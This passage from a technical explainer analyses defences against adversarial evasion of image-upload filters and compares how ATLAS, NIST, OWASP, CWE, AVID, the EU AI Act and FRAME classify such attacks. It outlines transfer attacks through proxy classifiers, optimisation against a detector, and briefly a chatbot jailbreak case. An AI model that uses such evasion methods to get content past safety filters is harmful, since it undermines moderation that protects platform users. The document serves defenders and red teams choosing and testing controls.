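where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the defender knows only p_A, the safe assumption is that all other copies get the same label, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

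R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

For example, let σ = 0.25 and suppose that 90% of the noisy copies are labelled "banned". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.32. The proof works because moving the picture by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. However the classifier divides up the space, the share labelled "banned" can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

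A perturbation of length 0.2 could therefore reduce the share from 90% to 68% at worst, which is still a majority. At length 0.32, the lower bound falls to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample. Suppose all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. If the defender accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false guarantee, they can claim that p_A is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. Certifying a larger radius at the same noise level takes more copies, and the network has to classify every one. Smoothing therefore requires a lot of computation on a platform that receives millions of pictures.

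The certified distances are also small. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.32, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about a fifth of one 8-bit step. The L∞ budget of 4/255 that researchers use for ImageNet allows an L2 length of up to 6.1, which is 19 times as large. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also hides details the classifier uses, so p_A and ordinary accuracy tend to fall.

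The proof guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a banned picture that the smoothed classifier wrongly accepts gets the same kind of certificate. It also doesn't cover a patch, a rotation or any other change that exceeds the radius. Other certification methods can fail because of software errors. Talluri cites a benchmark by He and colleagues that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

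### Detecting altered pictures and suspicious queries

A platform can try to recognise adversarial inputs and reject them. One approach is a consistency check: classify the picture and a compressed copy, and flag the picture if the labels differ. This would catch many perturbations that were computed without compression in mind. An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the search, by solving

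minimise J(x′, t) + λ · D(x′)

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets its weight. The detector is then one more classifier to fool, and the defender has to test it against an adapted attack like any other defence.

Detectors also raise many false alarms when adversarial images are rare. If 10 in every million uploads were adversarial, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pictures would catch nine attacks and flag about 10,000 ordinary uploads. The platform would have to reject all the flagged pictures automatically or pay people to review them. These figures are invented, but false alarms typically outnumber real detections in searches for rare events.

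MITRE also includes monitoring for patterns of queries. This suits attacks such as HopSkipJump, which send many slightly different versions of the same picture. It does little against a transfer attack, in which the platform may receive only the finished picture. The detection entry covers inputs that an attacker has "modified or constructed", so it includes pictures from an image generator, which don't fit MITRE's definition of Craft Adversarial Data, the technique the entry is meant to counter.

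### Combining several classifiers

An ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If a picture has a 40% chance of fooling each of three classifiers, and their errors are independent, it fools a majority 35% of the time and all three 6% of the time. If the errors always coincide, both figures are 40% and the ensemble adds no protection. Adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, so real ensembles fall between these two cases. Goodfellow's group combined twelve networks and got little protection, but the networks were similar to one another. MITRE asks for members that differ in architecture, training procedure or features.

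The rule for combining the classifiers' outputs also matters. A platform that blocks a picture if any of three classifiers flags it is harder to evade than one that follows the majority, but it also blocks every harmless picture that any of the three wrongly flags. The phishing detector from the ATLAS case study benefited from this kind of diversity.

Combining models can also reduce the clean accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, lost the least clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's L∞ comparison. It scored 4.3 points below the best ordinary model, compared with an average of 12 points below.

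### Limiting queries and hiding scores

Query limits slow an attack but don't make the classifier more robust. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues would typically need more than seven years from one account. Their attack that uses all the scores would need 12 days, and Square Attack could often finish on the first day. Hiding the scores would rule out the last two attacks and leave only the slowest, so it makes sense to use both measures.

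MITRE acknowledges that attackers can spread their requests over many accounts or use stolen ones, and that request limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or run on an offline model. A transfer attack can do both. Hiding confidence scores also does little to stop it, since Papernot's group trained its proxy models on labels alone.

### Using several sensors

A printed sticker changes how an object looks to a camera, but not its shape or its distance. A car that also has lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can check whether an obstacle is really there. MITRE links the use of multiple sensor types to Evade AI Model, Physical Environment Access and Generate Deepfakes, but not to Craft Adversarial Data, since an extra sensor doesn't stop an attacker from computing a pattern.

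A second sensor helps more if it can detect the information the classifier needs. Lidar can confirm that a road sign is present, but it may not be able to read the speed limit on it. An infrared depth camera can distinguish a face from a flat screen, which MITRE mentions as a way to detect deepfakes. It would not have stopped the tax fraudsters if they could have replaced its feed in software, as they did with the ordinary camera. A platform that receives a picture file cannot use this defence because it has no second sensor.

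### Using the mitigation entries

A defender can use MITRE's links to see where in an attack each measure might help. For the uploader's transfer attack, they include the following:

| Step | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|
| Copy the hosted classifier (Train Proxy via Replication) | Output obfuscation, query limits |
| Or download a public one (Use Pre-Trained Model) | Limit Public Release of Information |
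| Compute the perturbation (Black-Box Transfer) | Hardening, restoration, detection, ensembles |
| Test the picture (Verify Attack) | Output obfuscation, query limits, access controls |
| Upload it (Evade AI Model) | Hardening, restoration, detection, ensembles, several sensors |

The links are useful for finding gaps. For example, a platform that relied only on query limits could not stop an uploader who used a public classifier and submitted one picture. Keeping technical details secret could make it harder to choose a good proxy, but people can still download and try other classifiers.

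MITRE grades the evidence for attack techniques but not for mitigations. One sentence lists both adversarial training, which has been independently tested for years, and defensive distillation, which failed. The entries also give no success rates, norms or budgets, and the reasons for linking a mitigation to a technique are often generic. MITRE writes that "hardened models are more robust to adversarial inputs" for all five ways of crafting adversarial data, including backdoor triggers. But training a network to withstand faint perturbations is no reason to expect it to ignore a trigger, such as a white square, that it has learned to respond to.

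A defender therefore has to measure a defence's effect on their own system. MITRE's entry on AI red teams, added in July 2026, describes how to organise such a test, including specifying what the attacker knows and recording both failed and successful attacks. The platform's team could use several public classifiers to compute perturbations for banned pictures, make the perturbations as large as possible while keeping the pictures recognisable, and count how many pictures get past the complete filter. It should run the same test without the defence, and check how many harmless pictures the filter blocks with and without it.

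## How other frameworks classify evasion

A team that finds altered pictures getting past its filter has to describe the problem to people who may not use ATLAS. An auditor may want a term from the NIST taxonomy, a software supplier may want an entry from a list of known weaknesses, and a lawyer will ask about the European Union's AI Act. These sources label the same attack differently because they were written to answer different questions.

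### What the attacker wants to damage

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive from generative AI, then sort attacks mainly by the attacker's objective. Evasion (NISTAML.022) and Black-box Evasion (NISTAML.025) are both integrity violations, in which the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker. They differ in the capability the attacker needs, which is control over the input for Evasion and query access to the model for Black-box Evasion.

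NIST's index lists evasion (NISTAML.022) and black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) at the same level, but the text makes black-box evasion a subsection of evasion. White-box evasion has no identifier, so "NISTAML.022" in an incident report could mean a white-box attack or evasion in general. Transfer attacks have their own subsection but no identifier. An attacker who trains a proxy on a hosted classifier's outputs fits NISTAML.025, and copying the classifier this way may also count as Model Extraction (NISTAML.031), a privacy compromise. An attacker who prepares an image on a downloaded public classifier and submits it once never queries the target during preparation, so NISTAML.022 is arguably the better match.

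NIST's identifiers separate some attacks that ATLAS groups together. Backdoor poisoning and inputs that waste energy each have their own number, whereas Craft Adversarial Data in ATLAS covers backdoor triggers and mentions energy consumption. That makes the NIST numbers more convenient for collecting research on evasion alone. (In June 2025, NIST noted an error on the page where the index begins, according to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues, so anyone copying the numbers should look for a corrected edition.)

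The generative half of the taxonomy has no entry for evasion. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that people also use generative models for predictive tasks, which gives an analyst some reason to use NISTAML.022 when an altered picture makes a vision-language model name the wrong category.

NIST's taxonomy uses the label "evasion" for attacks that may not involve a computed perturbation. Its real-world examples include more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, an American verification service, in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. Another example is a New Jersey man who allegedly wore wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Nothing in the description suggests that anyone calculated a gradient.

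### Sorting by method instead

In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues of the Japan AI Safety Institute compared the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS with a simpler scheme of their own. They sort attacks by technical method into eleven types, including evasion. They match evasion to both NIST identifiers and to three ATLAS techniques: Evade AI Model, Erode AI Model Integrity and Craft Adversarial Data.

This works as an index, but it omits the preparations for a transfer attack. An investigator who used only those three entries would look for the altered image and could miss the thousands of earlier queries used to train the proxy model.

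Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise NIST's scheme for overlap. Model poisoning has three identifiers, and they argue that Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs describe the same attacks in terms of different objectives. The criticism is fair for those entries but applies less to evasion, whose two identifiers share an objective. Sorting attacks by method also doesn't make categories match one to one across schemes. In their comparison, Craft Adversarial Data corresponds to both evasion and energy-wasting inputs, and Erode AI Model Integrity corresponds to both evasion and data poisoning.

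Using a single evasion type avoids the ambiguity in NIST's numbering, but the label then omits the attacker's access. The researchers record access in a separate table of published attacks, along with the kind of data and model.

They also include attacks on the explanation of a classifier's decision, which the strict definition of an adversarial example leaves out. Some classifiers come with a heatmap that marks the parts of a picture that influenced the decision. An attacker can alter the picture so that the heatmap marks the wrong parts, even if the label is still correct. This could mislead someone who relies on the heatmap to check the classifier.

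### Which controls help

OWASP's *AI Exchange* may be more useful to someone choosing defences. It is a free guide to AI security that links threats to controls, published by an international organisation best known for its lists of web-security risks. A 2024 version of its chapter *Threats through use* covers attacks carried out by giving a model inputs and reading its outputs. The chapter classifies evasion as one of these threats, and attacks with small perturbations as one category of evasion.

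OWASP describes the purpose of each control and, for some, the risk that remains. Rate limits slow down attackers who try many inputs, so the remaining risk is an attacker who needs only a few, such as the uploader with a downloaded proxy. OWASP also compares its controls with existing standards and notes that ISO 27002, a list of information-security controls, has no equivalent to this use of rate limits.

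On detection, OWASP adds that statistical tests on individual pictures can catch transferred examples, which monitoring a user's queries may miss.

A control's presence in the guide is not evidence that it works. The 2024 version suggests gradient masking to improve robustness and warns that it may not stop every attack. However, the same entry references the work in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke such defences.

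Later editions of the OWASP AI Exchange divide evasion by what the attacker knows and give "transferability-based evasion" its own heading. OWASP also has a draft Machine Learning Security Top Ten from 2023, whose first entry, Input Manipulation Attack, includes adversarial examples. OWASP's better-known list for language-model applications is of little use for an ordinary image classifier.

### What is wrong with the product

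MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaws in software and hardware. Its entry *CWE-1039* covers products that automatically recognise images, sound or other complex data but don't "properly detect or handle" inputs made to be recognised as something else. The entry describes a property of the product, which exists whether or not anyone attacks. In the uploader's case, the company's hosted classifier has this weakness. The platform's filter arguably has it too, if the platform relies on the classifier's answer without any other check.

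MITRE does not define "properly" by a norm, perturbation budget or error rate. The best of the four robust ImageNet classifiers in the earlier comparison still misclassified more than a third of pictures under AutoAttack. So on a strict reading, practically every image classifier used for security has this weakness, and developers have no agreed way to show that they have fixed it. MITRE asks for careful review before anyone assigns the entry to a reported vulnerability, because the entry is very abstract and has no more specific entries below it.

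The actual reports are varied. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists six vulnerabilities under the entry, including these three:

- In 2025 Microsoft reported that an attacker could spoof Windows Hello, its biometric login system, locally. The record repeats the name of the weakness but doesn't describe the input.
- In AiDex, a logged-in user could misuse the chatbot to list other people's credentials.
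- In several Cisco products, specially made file-transfer traffic could get past the network inspection software.

Only the Windows Hello record plausibly involves altered pictures. The AiDex case fits CWE-1039 because MITRE includes prompts that "jailbreak" a chatbot, while OWASP classifies these as prompt injection, separate from evasion. A count of CWE-1039 reports would therefore be a poor measure of adversarial examples against image classifiers.

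MITRE's suggested remedies also need care because they include defensive distillation, a method that has been broken. MITRE describes it as a step applied before the input reaches the model, but it is a way of training the model.

### The camera hijack as an adversarial example

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has its own taxonomy, which *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in a review of sources on AI threats. The taxonomy's "Security" section includes a Model Bypass category with three subcategories: Bad Features, Insufficient Training Data and Adversarial Example. AVID classifies the Shanghai tax fraud, in which two people fed a face check a video made from a victim's photograph, under Adversarial Example.

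The formal definition has three requirements, and the fraud meets at most one:

| Requirement | The tax fraud |
|---|---|
| The input is x + δ, an original picture plus a perturbation | The nearest thing to x is the stolen photograph. A photograph and a video are lists of different lengths, so there is no δ to calculate. |
| ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Nobody set a budget, and without δ there is nothing to measure. |
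| The classifier gives a wrong label | The identity was right for the face in the video. The label was wrong only if the classes were "live" and "not live". |

AVID's label is wrong by the formal definition. It is easier to defend under the glossary by Vassilev and colleagues, which sets no limit on the size of the change and requires only a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. AVID could have avoided the problem by using only the label Model Bypass, which is accurate regardless of how the fraudsters made the video.

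AVID classes the record as an "ATLAS Case Study", so it isn't independent evidence, and anyone who counts incidents across both databases would count this fraud twice. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website, too few to estimate how common any attack is. They also write that AVID doesn't cover deployment, but this record and an example they reproduce both list deployment as the stage.

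### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion". This is again the broad definition, with no limit on the size of the change, so both a face-swapped video and a faint perturbation could qualify.

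These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted, doesn't include filtering uploads to a platform, so the uploader's attack would probably fall outside Article 15. For the systems it covers, the article sets no budget or minimum robust accuracy. Technical standards may supply some of this detail, and OWASP claims that its AI Exchange shaped the draft security standard for the Act.

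### How large the risk is

An owner with limited time also needs to know which attacks to deal with first. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way to score them. The owner answers a questionnaire about the system and a particular kind of attacker, and the software combines the answers with success rates from published papers. For each attack it calculates

L = feasibility × published success rate

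separately for digital and physical versions, and then

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

The risk score is ten times this likelihood multiplied by an impact score, with a maximum of 10.

The software splits evasion by the attacker's level of access. The owner states whether an attacker gets full access to the model, its scores, only its decisions or no feedback at all. If the owner answers "only decisions", the software sets the risk of white-box and score-based attacks to zero. That is reasonable for attacks that need full access to the target or its scores. But the uploader has full access to the proxy, so an attack computed from the proxy's gradients may still be possible when the white-box risk is set to zero.

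Using published success rates is a larger problem. In the test on commercial cars, three sticker attacks had an average published transfer rate of 51.6%, but only 6.67% of the tests on cars succeeded. With a feasibility of 0.5, an impact of 1 and no digital version, the published figure gives a risk score of 2.6 and the measured one gives 0.3, so the owner would overestimate the risk about eightfold.

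Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract the success rates from papers. When they checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. The fields they describe include the type of access, the model, the dataset and whether the attack was physical, but not the perturbation norm or budget. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time with a budget of 16/255 could therefore count the same as one that succeeds equally often with a budget of 2/255.

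### The transfer attack in every framework

Suppose the uploader trains a proxy on the hosted classifier's outputs, uses the proxy to compute a perturbation, and gets the banned picture past the platform's filter. The table lists each framework's closest label for this attack and the information that comes with the label.

| Framework | Label | Access | Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
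| ATLAS | Train Proxy via Replication, Black-Box Transfer and Evade AI Model, among others | Yes | Yes, as a tactic | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Black-box Evasion (NISTAML.025) | Partly | Integrity violation | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Evasion | In a separate table | No | No |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Evasion | In later editions | Integrity of the model's behaviour | No |
| OWASP Machine Learning Top Ten | Input Manipulation Attack | No | No | No |
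| CWE | CWE-1039 | No | No | No |
| AVID | Adversarial Example (S0403) | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Adversarial examples or model evasion, if the system is high-risk | No | No | No |
| FRAME | Evasion, split by the feedback the target returns | Yes | Integrity, as an impact | From published papers |

None of the labels specifies a norm or a perturbation budget, or separates targeted from untargeted attacks. The goals in the table are broader, such as getting past a defence or damaging the integrity of a system's outputs.

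ATLAS is the best choice for reconstructing an incident because it has entries for the preparations as well as the upload. NIST's terms suit a contract or an audit, where both sides need shared definitions, provided they state the attacker's access in words. OWASP's guide helps a team compare controls and see what each one doesn't cover. CWE-1039 is the entry to cite when reporting a flaw to a supplier. Article 15 matters to providers of high-risk systems. FRAME can help an owner decide what to test first, but its scores can't replace the test. AVID is useful mainly for finding individual cases, whose details the reader should check.

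To show how well a classifier resists attack, the team has to supply the missing figures itself. A useful entry, with invented numbers, might read: "NISTAML.025, transfer from a proxy trained on 5,000 queries, untargeted, L2 budget of 2, 60 of 200 banned pictures accepted, compared with 4 of 200 unaltered." Another team could repeat that test, which it couldn't do from the identifier alone.
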